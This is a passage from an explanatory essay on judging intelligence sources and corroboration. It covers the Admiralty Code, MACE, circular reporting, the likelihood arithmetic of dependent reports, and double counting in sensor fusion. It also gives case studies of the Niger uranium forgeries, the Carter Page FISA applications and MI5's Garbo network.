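The fifth has support from Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They argue that numbers are more precise and compact than words, can be presented to a decision-maker in a chart or table, and direct attention to events that can later be confirmed. They also point out that numbers can be scored. If an evaluator gives 70% to a hundred reports and only 40 turn out to be true, the service can see that the evaluator is overconfident. It cannot do this with "fairly reliable", because the phrase does not specify a rate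 of success. In a related argument, NATO analysts wrote in a 1970 letter, cited by Samet, that a numerical system would work across languages and with computers.

These arguments support using numbers, but a service could use two. An evaluator might write that 80% of a source's past reports proved right and that this item has a 60% chance of being true. That would meet the fifth premise without merging the two ratings.

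The fourth premise is weaker than it was in 1975, because later experiments did not find that the number dominates. Where people do confuse the two scales, merging them would not solve the problem. An evaluator who lets a source's reputation influence the credibility grade would presumably let it influence a single probability too, and nobody could detect it. Researchers could discover the problem in the 1968 exercise only because evaluators had recorded two separate grades, which matched more often than they should have.

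The third premise is true on the day of grading but becomes less true as new evidence arrives, because an analyst revising the estimate needs to know which evidence it already includes.

The case for two grades is strongest against the second premise, because readers have to decide what to do next as well as what to believe. Samet's captains gave a 40% chance to a possible claim from an unreliable source (E3), 42% to a doubtful claim from a fairly reliable source (C4), and 38% to an improbable claim from a completely reliable one (A5). A single scale would put all three at about 40%. But a reader of the E3 report should look for a better source, while a reader of the A5 report should urgently talk to the source, who is almost never wrong, and perhaps recheck the reports that the claim contradicts. A reader who sees only the combined figure cannot tell a poor source from an unlikely claim,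 and may treat a warning from the service's best informant like a report from an unreliable source.

Samet still wanted to keep this information. Under his scheme, the service would keep a running record of how often each source proved right, with separate figures for different subjects if it used the source often. The record would help the people who manage collection, and analysts could use it when they knew nothing else about a report. Both sides therefore want a record of the source, but they disagree over whether the ordinary reader should see it beside each report.

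Samet also admitted that evaluators might not be able to supply good probabilities. For the scheme to work, about 70% of the reports marked 70% would have to be true, and he expected "formidable problems" in achieving this. He proposed training with feedback, and wanted laboratory and field trials to compare any new system with the old one. None of the experiments described here was such a trial, in which one group of analysts would get a single estimate, another would get two grades, and researchers would check whose conclusions were more often right.

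Until somebody does, it seems better to add a probability and keep the letter. The probability addresses the worst problem in Samet's data, which is that "usually reliable" can mean 55% to one officer and 90% to another. The letter takes up only one character and is the only part of the grade that indicates whether to doubt the source.

### MACE, a method for human sources

Readers still can't tell from a single letter why a source was doubted. In 2007 David Schum, who studied how lawyers and analysts reason from evidence, and Jon Morris proposed a more detailed way to judge human sources, the Method for Assessing the Credibility of Evidence (MACE). They drew on the long experience of courts in questioning witnesses.

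MACE separates a source's competence from the source's credibility. (In the Admiralty Code, "credibility" describes the item, not the person.) Competence means access and understanding. In the port case from earlier, it depends on whether the clerk's cousin was in the warehouse when the crates arrived and whether he would know a rocket part if he saw one. Credibility has three parts. Veracity is whether the cousin believes what he says. Objectivity is whether he based that belief on what he saw rather than on what he expected or hoped to see. Observational sensitivity covers his eyesight, the light that night and how close he stood. A source can fail any one of these tests and pass the others. The cousin did not open a crate, so he may be honest and still have guessed about the contents.

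The analyst works through a list of questions under these headings and notes which answers favour the source, which count against the source, and which questions nobody can answer. Unanswered questions also matter. A source who passes ten questions out of ten is in a different position from one who passes ten out of twenty-five with the rest unknown, although neither has failed any. The analyst then expresses these judgements as probabilities and works out how strongly the source's report supports the claim.

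The answers would tell a reader why a source got a low letter grade, such as a grudge or poor access. An analyst could also go through the list once for the clerk and again for his cousin, to judge them separately.

MACE's long questionnaire takes time to complete. Evaluators in the 1968 exercise left most reports without even a two-character grade, so they probably would not have answered a long questionnaire for each one. MACE would better suit a source on whom a large decision depends, if the answers about that source could be kept on file and updated. No trial of MACE with working analysts appears to have been published, so it is not known whether two analysts using it would reach the same judgement about the same source, or whether they would be right more often than a colleague who only assigned a letter grade.

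## When a second report counts as confirmation

Analysts usually become surer of a claim by finding another report that agrees with it. **Corroboration** is support for a claim from a further report whose origin is independent of the first. The 2003 definition of credibility grade 1 required a separate origin because a second report that shares the first one's origin may add no support.

Two reports are independent with respect to a particular claim if someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one report to predict the other. Each source may still be wrong, but they have no shared cause of error. Two people who watched a bridge collapse will give matching accounts because it collapsed, and those accounts can still be independent. They are not independent if the two witnesses have some other reason to agree, such as a talk in the pub afterwards, so having two different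 informants is not enough.

NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures describes **circular reporting**, the mistake of counting one origin as several sources, in two passages that give different mechanisms. The first defines it as "the use of intelligence from other disciplines or units as collateral" before all-source analysts have combined everything. A discipline here is a way of collecting, such as intercepting signals or talking to informants, and collateral is supporting material. A unit that intercepts telephone calls should therefore report only what it heard, without filling the gaps from an informant's report. Otherwise, an analyst who compares the two reports will find that they agree, partly because both draw on the same informant. NATO adds that disciplined reporting leaves an audit trail, which analysts can follow back to the collector when they have questions.

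In the other passage, from a paragraph on overloaded communications, NATO warns that many offices may retransmit a report from a single source, and that this also results in circular reporting. Circular reporting can therefore occur without anyone combining two reports.

According to NATO's guidance, using as many collection capabilities as possible provides corroboration, and its description of high confidence includes evidence from multiple capabilities. Counting capabilities is a reasonable shortcut, since a satellite and an informant seldom make the same error. But it leaves some room for mistaking repetition for confirmation, because reports from different capabilities can still share an origin.

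### How one origin comes to look like several

Agreement between reports can mislead in at least five ways, and a check that detects one may miss the others. All five could arise in the port case, in which a customs clerk passed on his cousin's remark about forty crates of rocket parts.

The simplest case is a relay. The clerk's report goes to a naval headquarters, an embassy and a customs liaison office, and each mentions it in its weekly summary. An analyst who searches for the port finds four documents. If the summaries kept the original report's number, the analyst can quickly see that all four come from the same report. If they dropped it, small changes in wording, such as from "about forty crates" to "several dozen containers", make the copies look like separate accounts.

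Two sources may also have heard the same story from a third person. Suppose a crane driver who drinks with the cousin tells another intelligence officer about the rocket parts. The clerk and the crane driver are separate informants with separate files, and neither report copies the other. To find the link, someone has to ask each man how he knows, and source protection may hide the answer, because both reports might describe the source only as having "indirect access". The crane driver's report makes it more likely that the cousin did tell the story, and less likely that the clerk made it up for money. But it adds nothing about what was in the crates, since the cousin never opened one.

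An organisation can also receive its own work back as another service's reporting. The analyst's assessment that the port has probably received rocket components goes to an allied service. That service mentions "rocket components at the port" in a summary without giving its source, and a month later the summary reaches the analyst as allied reporting. The summary has also dropped the word "probably", so the analyst's judgement now reads as a statement of fact. Both the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger and the Steele dossier on Donald Trump raised questions about whether reports had returned to their originator or been repeated until one source looked like several.

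Deception is harder to find, because an adversary can feed false information through several channels at once. A hostile service that wants to draw attention to the wrong port might plant the story with the cousin, park lorries where a satellite will photograph them, and have an officer gossip about missiles on an open telephone line. An analyst who traces the three reports will find three separate origins and no copying. NATO calls the intelligence community a primary target for hostile deception and tells analysts always to be cautious about their information, but this gives them little to act on. It is more useful to ask whether the adversary could have staged every report, and whether there is any evidence it could not have influenced.

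Finally, observers who have never met may share an assumption. Two photo interpreters in different countries study different pictures of the port, and both report rocket parts because they learned from the same manual that crates of this length hold rocket parts. If the manual is wrong, they are both wrong about the contents, though their pictures still corroborate the length of the crates. An analyst can separate these two claims by asking each interpreter what they saw and what they concluded from it, which is one reason to keep raw reports apart from assessments.

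### The arithmetic of a second report

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone reports on it, and each source affirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false, so one source will affirm 80 true claims and 180 false ones. A claim that this source affirms therefore has an 80 in 260 chance of being true, or 31%. Although the source is fairly good, the claim is still more likely to be false than true, because there were so many more false claims to begin with.

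A second, independent source affirms 80% of those 80 true claims and 20% of those 180 false ones. That leaves 64 true claims and 36 false ones, so a claim affirmed by both sources has a 64% chance of being true. Confirmation from a third independent source, equally accurate, raises the chance to 88%.

The **likelihood ratio** of a report is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For these sources it is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. To combine reports, an analyst writes the starting probability as odds and multiplies:

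odds after the reports = odds before × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × …

The starting odds are 1 to 9. They become 4 to 9 after one report, 16 to 9 after two and 64 to 9 after three, which correspond to the same 31%, 64% and 88%.

The ratio for each later report must account for the reports already received. If the second report is a copy of the first, it was certain to affirm the claim whether the claim was true or false. Its ratio is therefore 100% divided by 100%, or 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The probability stays at 31% no matter how many copies arrive.

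Real sources often fall somewhere between independence and pure copying. Suppose the second source copies the first half the time and otherwise checks independently. If the first source affirms a true claim, the second will agree in all of the copied cases and 80% of the others, or 90% overall. If the claim is false, it will agree in all of the copied cases and 20% of the others, or 60% overall. The likelihood ratio for the second report therefore falls from 4 to 1.5, and the two reports together put the probability of the claim at 40% instead of 64%.

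| Agreeing reports | All independent | Each later source copies the first half the time | All copies of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 31% |

It would take eight half-copied reports to reach the 88% that three independent ones provide. Even a little copying makes a second report much weaker evidence. If the second source copies only one time in ten, its ratio falls from 4 to 2.9, because it affirms true claims only slightly more often (82% instead of 80%) but false ones much more often (28% instead of 20%).

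The ratio of 1.5 also applies when the analyst doesn't know whether the second source copies, and thinks it equally likely that it always does or never does. The probability should again come to 40%. Finding out would move it to 31% if the source always copies or 64% if it never does, so calling the reporting officer may be more useful than getting another report.

If the half-copying source denies a claim that the first source affirmed, it cannot have copied the denial and must have looked into the matter itself. The denial therefore has the full weight of an independent one, with a likelihood ratio of one quarter, and returns the probability to 10%. An analyst who discounts a source's agreement because it often copies others should still give its disagreement full weight.

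Deception and shared assumptions need a different calculation, because neither involves one source copying another. In the earlier example, three agreeing sources gave a probability of 88% that the claim was true. If there is a 5% chance that an adversary has staged all three reports when the claim is false, the chance that all three sources affirm a false claim rises from 0.8% to about 5.8%, and the probability that the claim is true drops to 50%. A fourth agreeing report would lower it to 47%, because each honest source misses a true claim one time in five, so four honest sources often disagree, while staged ones never do. The result would be the same if the 5% were the chance of a mistake in a manual that all the sources had learned from.

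In practice nobody knows these percentages exactly, and the earlier experiments on the Admiralty Code suggest that two analysts would choose quite different ones. The calculation still helps show which facts matter. In these examples, doubts about independence change the answer by 24 to 57 percentage points, as much as most disagreements about the quality of a single source.

### Whether people notice a shared origin

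In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether readers allow for a shared origin when it is plainly marked. They ran five experiments, each with 240 adults recruited online. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same five articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A baseline group read only one article on each side.

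People who read about four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the economy would improve than the baseline group was. People who read four articles citing the same optimistic expert were 13 points more confident than the baseline group. Both this group and the baseline group had heard from one expert on each side, so they should have been equally confident if they were counting experts. People noticed the repetition, since most could pick the cited names from a list, and the pattern held even among those who made no mistakes.

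One explanation is that readers trust journalists to check their experts. The second experiment therefore replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax proposal. The students had no expertise and had been told to cite sources. Confidence rose by 12 points with four sources and by 11 with one. In the third experiment, participants had to identify the sources before giving their opinion, and confidence rose by 14 points with four sources and by 11 with one. This experiment showed some sign of discounting. When the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifth of the answers in each group, confidence was clearly lower with one expert than with four, though still above the baseline. A repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

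In their fourth experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people what they believed in principle. Half said that articles citing different sources were more believable, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred articles that all cited one source. Those who had said that different sources were better then read the articles. Their confidence was 20 points above the baseline when the articles cited four experts and 14 points above it when they all cited one. The researchers could not distinguish this six-point difference from chance, and concluded that people fall for the illusion even after rejecting it in principle. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in confidence when the articles shared a source.

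The fifth experiment had a different outcome. The articles were about whether a bear had appeared on a school campus, and the sources were students who said they had or had not seen it. Four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but four articles about one witness raised it by only 4 points, not distinguishable from zero. People can evidently discount repetition when it is obvious that a claim depends on who was there to see it. They had difficulty with forecasts and policy arguments, where it is less clear what would count as an independent source.

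This suggests a more charitable reading of the first experiments. Four economists who predict the growth of one economy have probably studied the same official statistics, so they are less independent than four witnesses. Researchers at the University of New South Wales made the independence explicit in an experiment described in UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022). They showed 200 people invented Twitter posts from news outlets about an election in a fictional country. The posts cited either the same pollster or different pollsters who had clearly worked separately and used different data. People found the true consensus more convincing than the false one.

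Sources that share an origin can also deserve some credit, because somebody who selects what to repeat acts as a filter. Yousif and colleagues point out that participants may have thought the students all chose one source because it was the most persuasive. If an editor with no information of her own would print nine in ten true reports and six in ten false ones, a report that appears in her paper gains a likelihood ratio of 90% to 60%, or 1.5, the same as the half-copying source added. An office that forwards everything it receives adds a ratio of 1. To decide how much a repeated claim has gained, the analyst has to ask what the person repeating it would have done if it had been false.

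This defence justifies only part of the behaviour in the experiments. It supports some extra confidence from four articles about one expert, but the articles would be almost as strong as evidence from four experts who had worked separately only if the journalists were very selective.

People also differ in ways that group averages hide. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real claims after reading imitation social media posts. Almost all of them moved towards a consensus, especially on claims that seemed to have a true answer. Most were no more persuaded when the people posting had reached their view separately than when they had relied on shared sources, but some were. In two experiments described in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, participants rated a claim repeatedly as supporting posts accumulated. At first they gave repeated and independent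 posts about the same weight, and they gave independent posts more weight only as the number of posts grew. People do seem to notice dependence, but late, since by the arithmetic above the gap should have been large from the second post onwards (31% against 64%).

None of these participants was an intelligence analyst, and analysts may do better because they are trained to watch for the problem. But the participants could see the name of every source. Analysts often see a disguised source, so they cannot discount a repetition that the disguise hides.

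### Double counting in sensor networks

Engineers face the same problem when several machines track one object and exchange estimates of its position. They call it double counting, rumour propagation or data incest. Their version is easier to study because a sensor's errors have known sizes, so engineers can calculate how overconfident the network becomes.

*Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the object-tracking software library Stone Soup, shows how a network can count the same data twice. Its example has two sensors and two fusion nodes, which are computers that combine estimates. Sensor 1 sends its data both to the main node and to the secondary node, which combines them with sensor 2's data and sends the result to the main node. The main node therefore receives sensor 1's data twice, the second time as part of a result that looks new. In a simulation with three moving targets, this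 network calculated a smaller uncertainty than a network without the duplicate route, although the measurements were the same. A naive observer might mistake the smaller uncertainty for better performance. The tutorial fixes the problem by cutting the link between sensor 1 and the secondary node. This works when somebody designs the whole network in advance, but the secondary node then loses sensor 1's data.

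Besides producing a misleading number, double counting can also cause new evidence to get too little weight. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes a simulation in which a car and a truck exchange estimates while tracking a van that is approaching a junction. When both vehicles treated each other's estimates as independent, they tracked the van fairly well at first. As the double counting built up, their estimates became so overconfident that new measurements got too little weight, and when the van turned, their estimate overshot the corner. An analyst who has counted one report five times may similarly give too little weight to the first contrary evidence.

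**Labelling data by origin** is the exact solution. Suppose the car and the truck each have an estimate with four units of information, where information is 1 divided by the variance (the average squared error). Three of those units come from a shared roadside sensor, and one comes from the vehicle's own camera. The correct total is 5 units because the three shared units should count once, but simple addition gives 4 + 4 = 8. With labels, the shared units can be identified and subtracted: 4 + 4 − 3 = 5.

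A channel filter does this subtraction. It keeps a running record of the information that the machines at both ends of a link already have. *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (Dagan, Cinquini and Ahmed, 2022) explains that the filter is designed for networks with a single path between any two machines, where messages always arrive. A lost message leaves the two machines with different records of what they share. In the paper's simulations and robot tests, the wider method that included the filter still avoided overconfidence when half of the messages were lost, although there was no mathematical guarantee that it would.

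In networks with loops, information can return to its sender after several steps, so machines must keep more detailed records. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) states that exact fusion requires tracking the pedigree of every piece of information a machine has sent or received. In *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*, Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck (2021) have each machine keep a separate list of error terms for each sensor and send these lists along with its estimates. A receiving machine can then work out how much of an incoming estimate it already has. The lists grow with every time step, so the researchers keep only the recent terms in full and replace the older ones with a cautious upper limit, which makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

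Radtke and colleagues also have to deal with machines whose estimates agree too well even though they exchanged no measurements. Two trackers may start from the same initial guess or use the same model of how the van moves. When the van moves in a way the model doesn't predict, both go wrong in the same direction. The two photo interpreters with one manual have the same problem. Labels on the measurements would not reveal the shared assumption, so the machines need to record their assumptions separately.

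Labels cannot remove duplication from every network either. In *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013) studied online ratings, where each person combines a private experience with the ratings already posted and then posts another, so later ratings reuse earlier opinions. The paper gives the exact conditions that a network of such influences must meet for the duplication to be removable.

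**Covariance intersection** is for cases in which nobody knows what two estimates share. For a single quantity, such as the van's distance along the road, let x₁ and x₂ be the two estimates and P₁ and P₂ their variances. The combined variance P and the combined estimate x are:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω × x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂/P₂]

The computer sets the weight ω (omega), a number between 0 and 1, to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. The formula for independent estimates is 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂, and the only change here is that the two terms are given weights that add up to 1. For a position in two or more dimensions, the formula stays the same except that P₁ and P₂ become covariance matrices, tables that also describe how errors in different directions are related.

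That change prevents double counting. In the example of the car and the truck, each estimate consists of three shared units and one private unit. With weights of one half each, the shared part contributes 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 units, which is correct. Any weights that add up to 1 would give the same 3 units, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how large the shared part is. The private parts contribute 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit, when they should contribute 2. Covariance intersection therefore arrives at 4 units, where the correct total is 5 and naive addition gives 8. It never overstates what the vehicles know, but here it discards half of what each learned on its own.

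For a single quantity, covariance intersection can do no better than the better of the two estimates. Forsling and colleagues give an example in which the estimates have variances of 1 and 4. If the estimates were independent, combining them would reduce the variance to 0.8. Covariance intersection sets the weight ω to 1, which keeps the first estimate and ignores the second, because the second might contain nothing new.

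Covariance intersection helps more when two observers are good at different things. Suppose the car measures the van's position with a variance of 1 across the road and 4 along it, and the truck, coming from a side street, has these variances reversed. If the estimates were known to be independent, combining them would give a variance of 0.8 in each direction. Covariance intersection gives 1.6 in each, but the total of 3.2 is still well below the 5 that either vehicle has alone.

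The method guarantees that if neither original estimate understates its uncertainty, the combined estimate won't either, whatever the hidden dependence between them. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved that no other method can guarantee a smaller uncertainty for two estimates whose dependence is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a better method sometimes exists. The guarantee fails if a source lies or is much less accurate than it appears, so the method doesn't protect against deception.

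The same weighting can be applied to yes-or-no claims. Two agreeing reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would combine to 4^ω × 4^(1 − ω), which is 4 for any ω. An analyst who knew nothing about how the two sources were connected would therefore treat them as one and stay at 31%. If the sources were independent, the correct estimate would be 64%, and staying at 31% might delay a warning that the evidence already justified.

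But complete ignorance is rare, and partial knowledge can recover some of the loss. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, replaced the single weight with several, to avoid discounting parts of an estimate known to be independent. In a large tracking simulation, this gave more accurate estimates and overstated their uncertainty less. An analyst at the port could do something similar by hand. The clerk and the crane driver may both have heard the story from the cousin, so their reports should count as one until somebody has asked them where they heard it. The satellite picture of the lorries cannot have come from the cousin, so unless someone staged the scene, it should get full weight as evidence that a delivery took place.

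## Cases in which one origin was counted as several

The analyst at the port could ask the clerk and the crane driver where they had heard about the rocket parts. In two well-documented American cases, officials asked a similar question too late or accepted an answer that did not address it. In the Second World War, German intelligence officers could ask their spies in Britain anything, but British officers wrote the replies.

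### Uranium from Niger

On 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of recent Iraqi attempts to buy large amounts of uranium in Africa. The uranium was yellowcake, a concentrate that needs much more processing before use in a reactor or a bomb. The most detailed American evidence came from a single set of forged papers about a sale by Niger.

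A foreign intelligence service gave the CIA the story in three reports between October 2001 and March 2002. The American inquiries withheld the service's name, but journalists have widely identified it as SISMI, Italy's military intelligence service. The first report described a planned shipment of several tons. The second contained what the service called the verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons a year. The CIA later concluded that the reports were based on the forgeries. At the time, it had no documents to examine and the service did not explain how it had obtained the information, so the CIA could not see where the story came from.

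Analysts could still count the sources correctly at this point. In February 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) summarised the second report without commenting on its credibility, and Vice President Dick Cheney asked the CIA about it. CIA analysts replied that the claim came only from one foreign service and lacked crucial details. But over the next year, more and more material seemed to support the claim.

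| What American officials had by early 2003 | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Three CIA reports of an agreement to sell uranium | The forged papers, through one foreign service |
| A French statement that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger | The same papers |
| An account by Niger's former prime minister of meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 | His own memory of a meeting at which nobody discussed uranium |
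| Reports of an Iraqi ambassador's trip to Niger in February 1999 | A real trip, whose purpose is disputed |
| A US Navy report of uranium in a warehouse in Benin | Unclear, because nobody telephoned the businessman named in it |
| The British government's published claim | Intelligence that Britain has not released |

The former prime minister's account came from Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador whom the CIA sent to Niger in February 2002 to look into the story. The former prime minister told Wilson that a businessman had pressed him to meet some Iraqis about "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He met them but steered the conversation away from trade. The CIA officer who handled Wilson's report thought this gave some confirmation of the foreign service's story. The former prime minister's account had a separate origin, but it supported a different claim, that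 Iraq may have wanted to ask for uranium. It was not evidence that Niger had agreed to sell any, and Wilson's contacts denied knowing of such a contract.

The papers themselves reached the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. An Italian journalist brought copies and wanted the embassy to authenticate them, because her source was asking for 15,000 euros. An analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau quickly became suspicious, because one of the accompanying papers described an implausible military campaign involving both Iraq and Iran and carried the same embassy stamp as the uranium papers. CIA analysts did not ask for copies until January because they believed that the foreign service had already given them the text and that the papers would add nothing. The text was the same, but this made the papers more important, because a forgery would discredit the foreign service's reports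 as well.

A shared mistake could have revealed the connection. The forged papers and the foreign service's reporting both gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, when it was a Friday. Two independent accounts are unlikely to give the same wrong weekday.

Asking a service where it got its information may not reveal a common origin. In November 2002 a French official told American diplomats that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The following February, the CIA asked a foreign service, unnamed in the published inquiry, whether its information about a 1999 deal had come from another service. The service replied that the information was of "national origin". On 4 March 2003 the US government learned that France had based its initial assessment on the same forged papers. Whether or not the unnamed service was French, its answer ruled out a borrowed report but not a common origin,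 since two services can each obtain the same forgery themselves.

When the United States gave the forged papers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in February 2003, it admitted that it had questions about some details. It also cited reporting that suggested Iraq had tried to buy uranium. That reporting was the foreign service's three reports and the one on Wilson's trip. The inspectors thus received the forgeries together with reports that were based on them.

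The IAEA exposed the forgery within a month by comparing the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government. It found faulty letterheads, forged signatures, wrong official titles and a reference to an outdated law. It told American diplomats on 3 March and the UN Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Niger Conclusions* (2004) found that analysts could reasonably suspect an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium until the papers arrived in October 2002. It criticised the CIA for not obtaining copies, and both the CIA and the DIA for missing obvious problems once they had them. It also found that the agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 overstated the evidence by saying that Iraq was "vigorously" trying to procure uranium. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, called the delay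 in checking the papers a major failure of the intelligence system.

These findings mainly concern authentication, but the drafting of the president's speech also shows how a claim's origin can become harder to see. The speechwriters had drawn on both American intelligence and a British government dossier. A CIA official and a White House official agreed to cite the British because their claim was already public. The attribution protected classified information, but it gave listeners no way to tell how much of the American case depended on one foreign service. It also suggested that an ally had reached the finding independently, which may or may not have been true.

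#### The British claim

Britain maintained that its claim had a separate basis, and the Butler Review, an official British inquiry, agreed in July 2004. It found that the government had intelligence from several sources that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium, and separate intelligence about Iraqi inquiries in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It judged that both the British claim that Iraq had sought uranium and Bush's sentence were well-founded, and noted that Britain had never claimed that Iraq bought any. The review concluded that the forged papers did not undermine the government's assessment, because the government did not have them when it made the assessment.

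That last argument is weak on its own, because the CIA did not have the papers either when it received the three reports that depended on them. Britain's sources could also have depended on the papers, by seeing them or by hearing about them from someone who had. If the sources were as separate as the review found, the forgery does not undermine the British claim, but outsiders cannot check that finding because the intelligence remains secret.

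The sources may also have shared an assumption. Uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports, and the Butler Review treated this as a reason to find the intelligence credible. But it could also have led several sources who heard that Iraqis had visited Niger to guess separately that they came for uranium, as the former prime minister did.

The ambassador who made the February 1999 trip told the IAEA that he had gone to invite Niger's president to Iraq. Iraq, which had an obvious interest in the answer, supplied extracts from his travel report that supported his account. The IAEA found no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, but said it could not prove that Iraq had never sought any.

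The MP Lynne Jones wrote in *The Butler Review* that she was disappointed with how the British inquiry had treated doubts that she and a colleague submitted. Talking Points Memo, an American political website, accused both the Butler Review and the Senate committee of leaving out key details. The main evidence for the alleged sale has been discredited, but whether Iraq made an approach in 1999 and whether Britain's sources were independent remain disputed.

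### The news article in the Carter Page applications

Carter Page was a foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In October 2016 the court that oversees surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gave the FBI permission to monitor him, and it later renewed that permission three times. The FBI's evidence included reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. Steele was working for Fusion GPS, a research firm hired by lawyers for the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign.

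The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found that these reports played no part in the FBI's decision to open the wider investigation on 31 July 2016, because the officials involved did not learn of them until weeks later. The investigation began with information from a friendly government about another Trump adviser. However, Steele's reports were central to the decision to seek surveillance of Page.

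On 23 September 2016, four days after the investigating team received Steele's reports, Yahoo News published an article by Michael Isikoff saying that American officials were looking into whether Page had met senior Russians in Moscow that July. Steele had reported the same alleged meetings. The FBI described the article in its application, so the court received the allegation from both a confidential source and a news organisation.

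Steele's information therefore reached the court by two routes, through the research he gave the FBI and through his conversations with journalists. Isikoff's article did not name him, so a reader could not tell that both routes began with Steele. Isikoff confirmed in 2018 that Steele had been a source.

In a footnote, the FBI told the court that the article generally matched Steele's research, but that it did not believe he had given the information directly to the press. It based this belief on his reported statement that he had shared the research only with Fusion GPS and the FBI. The Office of the Inspector General found that this premise was wrong and that the FBI's own records contradicted it, because Steele had said he also gave information to the State Department. The FBI repeated its belief about the article in the later applications. Before the last of them, some of its officials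 had learned that Steele had acknowledged in a court filing that he had contacts with the media.

Even if the FBI had been right about Steele's dealings with the press, the article might still have depended on him. Fusion GPS or its clients could have passed on his research, and Isikoff could have published it without speaking to him. Who gave Isikoff the information mattered for judging whether Steele had been open with the FBI, but to decide whether the article corroborated Steele, the FBI needed to know where the information originated.

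In 2018, Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee argued that the FBI had used the article to support Steele's account, although the article itself came from Steele. Democrats on the committee replied that the FBI had cited it to tell the court about Page's public denial of the meetings, not to corroborate Steele. The footnote makes it hard to argue that the FBI presented the article as wholly independent. But if the FBI cited the article only to introduce Page's denial, it could have said plainly that the article should carry no weight as evidence of the meetings. The article's other main claim, that officials were looking into Page, was true but did not support the allegation either, because the FBI was itself investigating him.

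Steele's reports were also less independent of one another than their number suggested. The first application used four of them, but much of his information came through one main intermediary, whom the FBI called the Primary Sub-source. The FBI interviewed this person in January 2017, and the account raised significant questions about the reports. For example, Steele had attributed information about WikiLeaks to a telephone call, but the Primary Sub-source did not recall any mention of WikiLeaks in that call. The last two applications omitted what the FBI had learned from the interview.

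The Office of the Inspector General did not independently check whether other evidence supported Steele's claims. It found that the FBI gave the court inaccurate information about his reporting and failed to correct it. These findings do not show that every claim in his reports was false, and neither would the fact that the article and the reports had the same origin.

### The double-cross system

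During the Second World War, the British Security Service, MI5, took control of German spies in Britain and used them to send false information to Germany. According to MI5, the Twenty Committee coordinated this work from January 1941. Its chairman, the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, later wrote that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". To the Germans, the reports seemed to come from many people working separately, but one group of officials decided what those people could say.

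The most successful of these agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard with the code name Garbo. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how he offered to help Britain in 1941, was turned away, and then persuaded German intelligence to send him to London as a spy. Instead he went to Lisbon, where he invented reports from Britain using a guidebook and library books. His German controllers apparently knew too little about Glasgow to notice the mistake when he claimed that men there would do anything for a litre of wine. In 1942 he reached London and began working with Tomás Harris, a Spanish-speaking MI5 officer.

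Together they invented 27 sub-agents, or 28 by another MI5 count, with detailed life stories. Some sub-agents had their own lines of communication. A supposed Venezuelan in Glasgow, known as Agent 3, wrote to the Germans in English and sent his letters to a separate address in Lisbon. MI5 officers composed these letters in their own office. Agent 3's brother, Agent 5, later wrote from Canada. The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* describes other imaginary members of the network reporting from North Africa.

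#### How MI5 manufactured a good record

The Germans would eventually discover some of Pujol's lies, so MI5 helped him earn their trust by also giving them true reports that they could not use. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of his imaginary agents described warships and troopships leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 sent the letter by airmail, postmarked well before the landings but timed to arrive too late to serve as a warning. The Germans told Pujol they were sorry about the delay and called his latest reports "magnificent".

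The same method worked on D-Day. On 5 June 1944, Pujol told the Germans to expect an urgent message at three the next morning. He planned to report then that troops near Southampton were about to leave for France, but the German radio operator did not come on the air. When the Germans later realised what they had missed, they blamed their operator and trusted Pujol even more.

An evaluator using the Admiralty Code could reasonably have given him a B or even an A, because his reports had often proved right. But his accurate reports had never warned the Germans in time to act, and past accuracy is poor evidence about a source's next report if an adversary chooses when the source is accurate. A better test would have been whether the British had lost anything through his reports that they would not willingly have given up.

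#### How MI5 manufactured agreement

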